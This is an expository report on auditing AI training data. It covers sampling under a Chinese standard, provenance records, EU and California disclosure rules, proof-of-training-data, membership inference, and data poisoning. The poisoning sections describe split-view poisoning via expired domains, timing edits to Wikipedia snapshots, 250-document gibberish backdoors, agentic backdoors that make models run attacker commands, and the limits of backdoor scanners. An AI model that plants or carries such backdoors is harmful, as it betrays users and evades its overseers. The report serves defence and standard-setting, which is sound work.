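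A single random sample is not enough to assess small parts of a corpus. If 0.5 per cent of the text is in a particular language, a random sample of 4,000 items would contain only about 20 in that language. Even if all 20 passed, as many as 14 per cent of the items in that language could be bad. The assessor would need to draw a separate sample for each language that makes up a small share of the corpus.

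Rare defects are even harder to detect by sampling. For personal data, the appendix again calls for a sample of at least 4,000 items, and every item that contains personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. If one item in 1,000 broke this rule, the chance of a clean sample would be 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 2 per cent. Web text contains so many names that an ordinary web corpus would probably fail this strict test. Yet even a clean sample shows only that the rate of violations is probably below 0.075 per cent, which would allow 7.5 million violations in a corpus of ten billion items. Sampling would almost certainly miss a few hundred documents planted by an attacker, so poisoning requires other defences.

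The check on each source is weaker, because the standard sets no sample size for it. A provider that examined 100 pages and found 5 bad ones could go ahead, although the true share of bad pages might be between about 2 and 11 per cent. Large websites also benefit from averaging, since a platform with 100 forums of equal size could stay under the limit even if four of them contained only illegal material.

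All these calculations assume an honest random sample. The standard applies to providers and serves as a reference for regulators and outside assessors, so the person drawing the sample may work for the provider. If 4.5 per cent of a corpus is bad, a provider that draws ten samples has about an even chance that at least one will pass, and it could report only that one.

The developer can also influence what counts as a failure. The standard's own definitions do not include "item". Suppose every web page has fifty sentences, and one page in five contains a single bad sentence. If an item is a page, 20 per cent of items fail, but if it is a sentence, only 0.4 per cent do. Lenient reviewers also lower the measured failure rate. If they overlook a quarter of the bad items, a corpus with 5.3 per cent bad items will appear to have 4 per cent. Statistical intervals do not account for such mistakes.

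The automated check covers so much data that sampling error almost disappears, but its accuracy depends on the software. If reviewers found 4 per cent of items bad and the software found 2 per cent, the corpus would pass both tests even though the software had missed half of the bad items. A developer could also clean a corpus with a keyword list and then test it with the same list. Nearly everything would pass, because cleaning would already have removed whatever the test could find. The appendix calls for at least 10,000 keywords and weekly updates, but not for a separate tool for testing.

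An outside assessor could prevent several of these problems. The developer would first finalise the list of documents and give the assessor its hash, so that any later changes could be detected. The assessor would then choose the random numbers, define in advance what counts as an item, and have two people review each item independently. This would take perhaps a few weeks of work for each type of data, which is little compared with the cost of training a large model. CSET questions how far China can enforce the stricter measures, because its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

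### What filters remove

A developer can raise its pass rate by filtering more aggressively, but that also removes good text. The Chinese appendix calls for at least 100 keywords for each kind of discrimination, including by ethnicity, gender and health. Words that appear in abuse also appear in news reports about it, in history lessons and in conversations among the people it targets. A classifier trained mainly on standard language may also mistake a dialect for low-quality writing.

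Suppose a dialect makes up 1 per cent of a corpus, and a filter removes 40 per cent of the dialect text but only 5 per cent of everything else. The dialect's share falls to about 0.6 per cent, yet the pass rate may rise because reviewers check only the text that remains.

A higher pass rate also doesn't mean that the model has improved. To test whether it has, a developer could train two models of the same size, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and compare them on tests in several languages and dialects. Both models need the same amount of text, since the filtered one might otherwise do worse simply because it had less to learn from. The same design works for deduplication. Doing this at full scale would roughly double the cost of training, so developers would have to use smaller models, and the results might not carry over to larger ones. Neither Article 10 nor the Chinese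 standard requires such a comparison.

The Chinese standard tests for excessive caution in the finished model. Its appendix calls for at least 500 questions that a model should answer, with at least 20 on each of a range of topics including ethnicity, gender and health, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those it is asked. It has no equivalent test for training data. An assessor could take a random sample of the text the filter rejected and report how much of it was harmless for each language and dialect. The developer would need to keep some of the rejected text long enough for this check.

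## Records of where training data came from

A reviewer who reads a paragraph in a training corpus can rarely tell who wrote it, when the developer copied it or whether the developer had permission. The developer therefore has to record these facts when it collects the data. The record of where data came from and what people did to it afterwards is called its provenance.

### What each field is for

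ETSI recommends recording only the source and date of public data. A fuller record would have about six fields. For example, a developer that copies a recipe from a Danish cooking blog might record the following:

| Field | Example entry | What someone can do with it later |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The page's full web address | Find every document taken from a site that an attacker controlled |
| Time of collection | 14 March 2026, 09:12 | Work out whether the developer copied the page before or after the attack |
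| Licence | "Non-commercial use only", with a copy of the site's terms | Settle a claim that the developer had no permission |
| Consent | The author's agreement, or any opt-out notice on the site | Act on a withdrawal of consent |
| Processing | Removed advertisements; translated into English | Trace an error to the tool that introduced it |
| Hash | A fingerprint of the stored text | Show that nobody has changed the stored copy |

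If the blogger asks the developer to delete her recipe, the developer can find it by its address and use the hash to find identical copies from other sites. A copy with one extra comma has a completely different hash, so to find near-copies the developer has to compare overlapping runs of words, which is slower. Deleting the text also doesn't remove what a finished model learned from it. The developer would need another field in the record listing the models it trained on each document, and might then have to retrain them.

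The licence is probably the least reliable field in a provenance record, because the person who uploads a dataset often doesn't own its contents. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited the licences of popular fine-tuning datasets in 2023 and found that the websites hosting them often omitted the licence or gave the wrong one. An assessor can compare a recorded licence with the original site's terms and look for an old version of the page in a web archive. Documents that the developer left out of the records are much harder to find.

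### Shared formats

Records are more useful if one company's software can read another company's records. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, has tried to make this possible for business data. Nineteen of its affiliates, including Walmart, Pfizer and Mastercard, wrote the first version of its provenance standards, published in July 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The standards organisation OASIS (2025) then announced a technical committee to develop them into a formal standard. The committee's draft, *Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*, is dated 7 May 2026 and went out for public review that month.

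In *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, Bobbit, a Cisco engineer who co-chairs the committee, describes eight categories of metadata that the Alliance considers essential. The records should show who is responsible for the data, what has happened to it and how people are using it. In its *Call for Participation*, OASIS envisages labels for whole databases and for individual tables and columns. This would suit an insurer's customer files better than a web crawl, where the address and licence can differ for every page.

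Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, is aimed more directly at machine learning. A Croissant file accompanies a dataset and describes it in machine-readable form. It has fields for the creator, licence and publication date, and it lists the dataset's files with their hashes, so a program can detect that a file has changed since publication. But it describes the dataset as the publisher packaged it, so if the publisher scraped web pages without keeping their addresses, the Croissant file can't restore them.

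Content credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), apply to single items, such as a photograph. The camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the picture, with a hash that ties the record to the file. A developer could use these records to keep AI-generated pictures out of a training set. The signature shows who vouches for the record, but the signer could be wrong or lying. Many websites also strip these records when they compress a picture, so a picture without credentials could have come from anywhere.

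Companies can adopt any of these formats privately. The EU and California require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but this summary is much less detailed than a record in one of these formats.

### What the EU and California require

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including those that release their models free of charge, to publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers all stages of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, but not material that a finished model only looks up.

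The most detailed requirement concerns websites that the provider scraped itself. The provider must name its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), describe how they behaved at paywalls and opt-out notices, and give the months in which they ran. It must also list the top 10 per cent of the domain names it scraped, measured by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

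The ranking favours large sites, so a list of 200,000 domains would probably include a newspaper's site but not the Danish cook's. The list gives only domain names, such as "example.com", so a novelist who finds a large book-sharing site on it still doesn't know whether the developer took her novel. The Commission recommends that providers answer rightsholders' requests about domains below the cut-off, but this is voluntary.

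The list doesn't cover pages that the provider got from someone else's crawl. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, counts as a publicly available dataset. For large public datasets, the provider gives the name and a link and, if it used only part of the dataset, explains how it chose that part. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of that type, such as text or images, used in training. A provider could therefore train on billions of pages from Common Crawl without naming any of the websites they came from.

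The template requires still less about data from private sources. A provider that licensed data from rightsholders ticks a box and states whether it was text, images or something else. It names other private datasets only if their use is already publicly known. The provider also reports the total amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, which are under a billion tokens (words or parts of words), between one billion and 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Two corpora in the middle range could differ in size by a factor of 10,000.

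California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to train generative systems released to the public since 2022. The summary must cover 12 items, which Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists in full. The law does not specify how detailed a "high-level" summary must be.

| Field | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Top 10% of domains the provider scraped; names of large public datasets | Sources or owners of the datasets |
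| Time | Months in which the provider's crawlers ran; latest date of data | Collection period; dates of first use |
| Licence | Whether the provider licensed data from rightsholders, and what type | Whether the developer bought or licensed data; whether it includes protected works |
| Personal data | Whether the provider used its own users' data, and from which services | Whether the data includes personal information |
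| Processing | Steps to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned or changed the data |
| Amount | One of three ranges for each type | Number of data points, in ranges if necessary |
| Hash | Not required | Not required |

AB 2013 goes further on a few points, such as requiring developers to disclose when they first used a dataset. But a developer could meet the requirement to disclose "sources or owners" with a list of websites or a phrase like "publicly available internet data". *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure as grouping its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. An illustrator would learn very little from these categories about whether her own drawings were used.

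### What developers have published

Since August 2025, developers releasing new models in the EU have had to publish a summary of their training content. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They did find four from smaller organisations and a similar document from Microsoft. They scored all five on 242 points, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus scored 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness, while Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33 and 25 per cent.

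The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Many more summaries appeared around then. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, searched for summaries that month and reported the results in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). None of the 39 summaries named the specific websites that the provider had crawled, although this is the template's most precise requirement. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl without saying which of its archive's dated editions they used, so nobody can look up which pages they had.

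Some of the wording was also too vague to be useful. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell from this whether the company used them on that model.

By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that the group thought should have one. The group had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's summary for Claude Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+. Pleias, a small French developer, received the top grades. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

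These grades measure how informative a document is and aren't legal findings. Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as mandatory, to reward providers that disclose more than they must. Small developers also tend to have less to explain. Apertus used public datasets and ran no crawler, according to the blogger Maynard, while Meta, OpenAI and xAI reported using every kind of source in the template. Bria AI, which trains its image model only on licensed pictures, got an A for usefulness partly because the template requires little about licensed data. A photographer couldn't tell from Bria's summary which agency had supplied the pictures.

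The high grades show that a developer can fill in the template properly, at least if its data is fairly simple, but they can't show whether a summary is true. The AI Office may check that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data.

### Committing to a corpus with a Merkle tree

A developer can make its records harder to falsify by committing to the corpus before anyone has a reason to dispute it. It could hash the whole corpus as a single file and publish the result, but it would then have to hand over the whole corpus to prove anything about one document. A Merkle tree, or hash of hashes, avoids this.

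Suppose a corpus has four documents, A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each document to get four fingerprints, a, b, c and d. It joins a and b and hashes the pair to get ab, then does the same with c and d to get cd. It hashes ab and cd together to get a single fingerprint, the root, and publishes it. With a common hash function, the root is 32 bytes long, and it reveals nothing readable about the documents.

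A year later, the woman who wrote C wants to know whether her text was in the corpus. The developer gives her its stored copy of C, along with the hashes d and ab. She hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd. If the result matches the published root, C was in the corpus that the developer committed to. To fake a match, the developer would have to find different inputs that produce the same hash, which is practically impossible with a good hash function.

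The author never sees A, B or D, but she does see d. If she could guess the exact text of D, she could confirm her guess by hashing it and comparing the result with d. Developers can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each document before hashing it.

The method scales well because each extra layer doubles the number of documents it can cover. A corpus of a billion documents needs only 30 layers, so the author would receive 30 hashes, which total just under one kilobyte.

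Proving that a document was absent takes more work. If the developer sorts the fingerprints in numerical order before building the tree, it can reveal two neighbouring ones and show that the disputed document's fingerprint would fall between them. Secret random numbers would complicate this, because the author couldn't compute the fingerprint herself. The proof covers only that exact text, so the training data could still contain a copy with a different headline.

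A published root also doesn't show what the developer did with the corpus, because nothing in the tree depends on the model's weights. The developer could commit to documents A, B, C and D but train the model on four others, or on A, B, C and D plus a library of pirated books, and the root would be the same.

### Checking that the model came from the data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to connect the two, called proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier its training data, code and settings, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The verifier then uses these to check the training run.

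1. **Recompute the starting point.** Training begins with random weights and takes the documents in random order. Under this protocol, the developer has to derive both from a hash of the whole dataset and a random number. The verifier repeats the calculation. Changing one character in one document would scramble the order, so the developer can't easily invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
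2. **Look for fresh memories.** A model does unusually well on text it has just trained on. The verifier takes a sample of the documents from each stretch of training and compares the model's errors on them before and after that stretch, using unseen documents as a baseline. If the developer skipped the documents or made up the checkpoint, the improvement will be missing.
3. **Measure how far the weights moved.** An unusually large jump between two checkpoints may mean that the developer added undeclared data or joined two separate runs.
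4. **Retrain part of the run.** The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared data and compares its result with the developer's next checkpoint. Small hardware differences prevent an exact match. The verifier therefore divides the gap between the two results by the average distance that the two runs moved, and accepts the stretch if the ratio is small enough.

With a 1 per cent sample, the new tests in the first two steps use about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training. The main experiment divided the training of a small language model, GPT-2 with 124 million weights, into 18 equal stretches, so retraining one stretch would add about 5.6 per cent. Retraining everything would be the surest check, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them together.

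Choi and colleagues tested the method by secretly adding data to a single stretch of training, using 5 per cent undeclared computer code in one version and 50 per cent more web text in another. The memory test missed both because the verifier can only test documents it knows about. The jump in the weights revealed the affected stretch, and retraining confirmed that something was wrong.

The chance of detection depends on how the developer spreads the undeclared data. If it is in 9 of 18 stretches of training, a verifier who retrains three at random has about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one that contains it. If it is all in one stretch, the chance is 17 per cent, unless the jump in the weights reveals it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data in a few stretches would escape detection. Their method therefore can't yet detect a copyright violation or a backdoor,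 which are two of the main reasons to check. It is better suited to checking a claim like "we trained on ten trillion words, none of them from military sources".

The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own outputs, because that data doesn't exist when training begins. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning after pre-training, so the method would leave a large part of a modern model's training unchecked. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the developer's training. Choi and colleagues present their tests as an opening proposal and don't claim they are provably secure.

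### Testing the finished model from outside

A rightsholder without access to checkpoints can try membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in the training data from the model's response to it. The simplest version assumes that a model assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. But a model also assigns high probability to clichés, whether or not it was trained on that exact text. LiRA, a stronger method, trains many reference models, some with the disputed text and some without, and checks which group the real model resembles.

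This is expensive, so most earlier work used weaker tests or very small models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied LiRA to models with between 10 million and one billion weights, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. The test worked better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that the test gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. Guessing would achieve an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would achieve 1. Most outsiders could afford only the weaker tests, and Hayes and colleagues note that earlier research had shown these to do little better than guessing.

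An AUC doesn't give an error rate directly, because the error rate depends on how high a score the tester requires before concluding that a text was used in training. For example, the scores of used and unused texts might follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.7. A test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the unused texts would then detect only about 6 per cent of the used ones, so a court could hardly rely on it to decide whether a developer used a particular article.

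The test is more informative for a publisher with 10,000 articles. On the same assumptions, it would flag about 100 articles if the developer had used none of them and about 565 if it had used them all. The difference is large enough to be useful evidence if the errors are mostly independent. The publisher would also need similar articles that the developer can't have seen, such as unpublished drafts, to measure the rate of false alarms. The largest model that Hayes and colleagues tested is much smaller than today's commercial models, so their figure may not apply to those. An API that returns only text also doesn't provide the probabilities that the test needs.

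### Trade secrets, lawsuits and confidential audits

Developers object that their choice of data is a trade secret. Mondaq compares it to a "secret recipe" that companies spend heavily on developing, and xAI has taken this argument to court. According to Popular AI, xAI claims that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. It also argues that California's AB 2013 is too vague and breaches the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. California replies that the law requires only general facts about a product and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. A district judge refused to block the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard xAI's case on 18 November but had not ruled by the 28th, so the law still applied.

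Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold exact proportions and cleaning methods than to withhold the names of websites. The Commission's template leaves out the exact mix of sources for this reason. Rivals can crawl the same public web themselves, although a list of 200,000 domains ranked by size would save them some work.

The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that EU disclosures may expose providers to legal claims elsewhere. A developer that names a site full of pirated books helps potential claimants, so it has a reason to be vague even when it has no secret to protect. Saying nothing also helps the developer because, as the Law Society notes, rightsholders have to prove that a provider used their work.

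One reply to both objections is to have an auditor check the records without publishing them. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, suggests using outside verifiers legally bound to secrecy. The verifiers would still have to decrypt the model's weights to run their tests, which creates another place where someone could steal them.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way for a verifier to test training data and model checkpoints without seeing the data or the weights. The verifier receives only hashes of the data and checkpoints. The developer confirms that a computer cluster trusted by both sides has no outside connection or permanent storage, then loads the originals onto it. The cluster runs the agreed tests, and the verifier learns the result.

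In principle, a confidential audit largely answers the trade-secret objection. It doesn't remove the legal risk, since a finding that a developer trained on pirated books would be relevant in court however the auditor reached it. It also does little for rightsholders if the auditor reports only to a regulator. They would gain more if they could submit a work and learn whether the developer had trained on it, as the Commission already recommends for domain names. With a Merkle tree, the developer could support a "yes" with 30 hashes. To trust a "no", the rightsholder would also need evidence that the developer had trained on nothing outside the tree, and the available tests can't provide that for a single book.

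## Protecting training data against deliberate poisoning

A document with a complete and accurate provenance record can still be poisoned. An attacker can publish a malicious web page under a free licence and wait for a crawler to copy it, and every field in the developer's record will be correct.

A model learns a backdoor the same way it learns everything else. Suppose a few hundred documents contain an odd string of characters, always followed by nonsense. Predicting nonsense after that string reduces the model's errors on those documents, so training reinforces this behaviour. The string appears almost nowhere else, so the clean text does little to correct it. Someone who tests the model without knowing the string will probably miss the backdoor.

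### How poison gets into web data

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. A developer may download the pictures years after someone compiled the list, and by then some of the domain names will have expired. Anyone can buy an expired domain and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) called this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the popular LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million pictures.

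Wikipedia's volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but many developers train on its official snapshots, which keep whatever an article contained when it was copied. Because the snapshot program copied articles in a fixed order on known dates, Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be copied to within about half an hour. An attacker could therefore have edited an article just beforehand. They estimated that malicious edits to 6.5 per cent of English articles could have reached a snapshot, although Wikipedia's limits on editing would have reduced this in practice. Carlini and colleagues made no edits and knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

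"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposes a hash check for datasets distributed as lists of image links. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash of each picture, and the downloader discards any picture that no longer matches. This stops split-view poisoning, in which an attacker replaces pictures after the list is compiled, but it also discards pictures that have only been resized or saved in another format. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer that enforced the check would have lost 62 per cent of the available pictures, most of them presumably harmless. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but attackers can design pictures to fool it. Even so, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study began publishing hashes.

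"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggests copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that trusted moderators can correct it. The delay would raise the share of vandalism caught from about 50 to 90 per cent. Neither remedy works for a general web crawl, which has no moderators and no trusted earlier copy.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on poisoned pre-training data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. To poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens, an attacker would then have to supply 260 million tokens, so large models looked relatively safe.

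Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

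Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens, so the backdoor should make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears. The researchers gave each model 300 openings of ordinary texts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so it rises sharply when a model produces gibberish. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

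The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests when the trigger was present. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

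Souly and colleagues' main result covers one simple behaviour, producing gibberish, in models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Anthropic notes in its account of the study that earlier researchers had found it harder to make models write insecure code or bypass their safeguards. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor straight after pre-training, so they did not show that it would survive fine-tuning.

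Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. It adds that attackers mostly struggle to get their documents into a training set, however many they write. Both points are fair, but inspecting the data helps only if the defender can recognise poisoned documents.

### More harmful backdoors

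Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor meant to trigger a more dangerous behaviour, running an attacker's command, and followed it through the rest of training. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and poisoned only this data. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent, which carries out tasks by running commands on a computer.

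With 0.1 per cent poison, the largest agent produced the command for 92.7 per cent of the test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text of a kind that might already be on the victim's machine, and for 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant. Both figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so a success rate of about 8 per cent per attempt would be enough to produce the higher figure.

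Clean fine-tuning hardly weakened the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first stage and 92.7 per cent after the last. Larger models were more vulnerable: the success rate was 13.1 per cent for the smallest model and 51.9 per cent for the middle one.

The attack was much weaker with less poison. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest agent produced the dangerous command for only 1.4 per cent of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that reliably produced gibberish. Hu and colleagues did not test the ordinary trigger at this level. A standards writer could reasonably plan for attacks with a few hundred documents, but should not assume that 250 are enough for every kind of attack.

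These results also undermine some official advice. The May 2025 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners including the US National Security Agency and the FBI recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that mixing extra clean data in with the poisoned data made very little difference. Training on clean data after the poisoned data did slowly weaken the German backdoor, so the order may matter.

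### Why a percentage limit misses poisoning

Random sampling works well for common defects, but planted documents can be extremely rare. Suppose 250 documents in a corpus of a billion are poisoned. A random sample of 4,000, the number in the Chinese standard, has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing even one:

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.001

The sample would need about 12 million documents to have a 95 per cent chance of including a poisoned one. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take 100,000 hours, or roughly 60 years of full-time work. If the readers recognised only half of the poisoned documents they saw, the sample would need to be about 24 million to give the same chance of finding one.

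A stricter percentage limit doesn't solve the problem. A limit of 5 per cent allows 50 million bad documents in this corpus, and even a limit of 0.001 per cent allows 10,000, which is 40 times as many as the gibberish attack needed. To exclude 250 bad documents, the limit would have to be below 0.000025 per cent, and checking that the corpus met it would again require a sample of about 12 million documents.

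Software can screen every document, which removes the sampling problem. But if a filter catches 99 per cent of the poison, an attacker who publishes 25,000 documents can still expect 250 to get through, provided the crawler collects them all. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly everything. Their most effective poison read like ordinary prose, so a filter that looks for strange formatting would probably miss it. They also cite research in which the trigger never appears in the corpus.

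A standard therefore needs requirements that control how documents enter the corpus and what happens if some of them turn out to be poisoned.

### Approved sources and fixed copies

A standard could require an allow-list, under which a developer trains only on sources it has approved. An assessor can draw documents at random and compare their recorded addresses with the list. This shows whether the developer followed the list but not whether the sources deserved approval. Carlini and colleagues describe any choice of trusted domains as "ad-hoc at best". Wikipedia would be on almost every list, although anyone can edit it. An attacker can also buy an approved domain after it expires, so the standard could at least require the developer to check that a domain hasn't changed owners since approval. A strict list would also exclude many small sites, which may supply most of the text in a less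 common language.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners share this doubt about trusted domains and suggest relying on agreement between sources instead. For example, a developer might use a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. The rule is less suitable for text, because an original article or recipe often appears on only one site. The agencies advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

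Once the developer has collected the data, it can make later tampering easy to detect. The guidance recommends a signed database that only accepts additions, so that an edited picture becomes a new entry and the old one remains. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the data. An assessor could test this by altering one file in a copy of the database and trying to start training. The system passes if it refuses to start. These measures protect against a dishonest employee or an intruder who changes the data later, but if a page was already poisoned when the crawler copied it, the developer will store and sign the poisoned version.

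The guidance also suggests that customers ask for a formal certificate that the training data contains no "known compromised data". An assessor could check this claim against a published list of bad sources. Limiting the promise to "known" compromises makes it realistic, but a supplier could honestly sign it while its data contained an undiscovered attack. The agencies call filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and say that nobody can yet prescribe a precise method.

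### Staging and screening

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has the most specific rules for data on its way into a developer's systems. It fills in three SP 800-53 controls:

- **AC-4, on information flow.** All external data must first go into a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Only data that passes screening may leave it, and anything that fails must go into quarantine.
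- **AC-4(15), on detecting unsanctioned information.** The developer must screen for poisoning, jailbreaks and other hostile content. This covers training data, test data, prompts, code, images, sound and video.
- **AC-4(9), on human review.** People must review data that the software has flagged or could not process, before anyone decides to accept or reject it. They may review all of it or only a sample.

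AC-4 is fairly easy to check. An assessor could put harmless marked files into the staging area, try to move them inside without screening and see whether any arrive. Other requirements are less clear. The draft's overview requires all external data to stay in staging until it has gone through both automated detection and human review, but the controls require human review only for flagged or ambiguous data. Assessors could easily disagree about whether a developer conforms if no one reviews its unflagged data.

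The draft sets no minimum detection rate and lets each developer choose its own thresholds. Thiergart and colleagues explain that reliable detection of hostile content "remains an open research problem" and that the best available measures are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They require developers to invest in detection research. An assessor can confirm that investment from a budget, but it may not produce a filter that works.

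False alarms are a further problem. Suppose a filter catches 248 of 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of a billion and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The quarantine would hold about 10 million harmless documents, or some 40,000 for every poisoned one. Reading them all would take more than 80,000 hours, so the developer would probably read only a sample. A sample of 4,000 would have about a 9 per cent chance of containing any poison. It would give a good estimate of how many flagged documents are harmless, but no estimate of how much poison the filter had missed, because the filter would already have released that poison from quarantine.

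An assessor could measure how much poison a developer's screening misses by adding several kinds of test documents to the data, without telling the developer which they are or what they look like. The result would apply only to those kinds of poison, but it would be much more informative than a statement that screening took place. The assessor and developer would have to remove the test documents before training.

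### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. Researchers have therefore built specialised scanners, which detect some backdoors well but have had only small trials.

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner lets a model write without a prompt and searches the output for memorised pieces of poison. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights, and their backdoors always produced a fixed output. With only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21 per cent. The scanner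 also found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next.

This approach depends on the model reproducing the poison spontaneously. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to Harry Potter, and that one wouldn't have activated the backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that a trigger can also be a set of small pieces scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

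Another method checks a fine-tuned model for backdoors by comparing the changes in its weights with those in clean models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), this test caught every backdoored model but also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). When corrected for the overall size of the changes, the test flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model. Its original false-positive rate came from models trained with a single recipe, but an assessor would often have to test models trained with a different one. The method also needs comparable clean models, which the developer of a very large model is unlikely to have.

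Some scanners search for the trigger directly. *ToxScreen* (2026) compares four such methods. One ranks candidate strings by how often they set off the bad behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, though this presumably requires the trigger to be among the candidates. The other three use the model's internal calculations to construct a string. They never found the trigger and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

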